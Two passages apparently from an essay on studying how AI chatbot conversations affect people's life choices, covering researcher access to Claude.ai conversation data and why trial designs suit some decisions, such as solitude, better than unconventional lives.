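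Few organisations other than the AI companies can reach that many users, and the companies have a stake in the result. Outsiders have begun to get some access. In a pilot, Anthropic ran analyses for researchers at Stanford and Oxford on about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each, from April and May 2026. A trial would need more access than that, because most of the outcomes it would measure occur outside the conversations.

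The same design could work for solitude, with more attention to loneliness and to whether friends keep asking. It suits unconventional lives much less well. After six months, the lawyer who joined the monastery would still be a novice, and it would take decades to find out whether the teacher's plan for old age was good.
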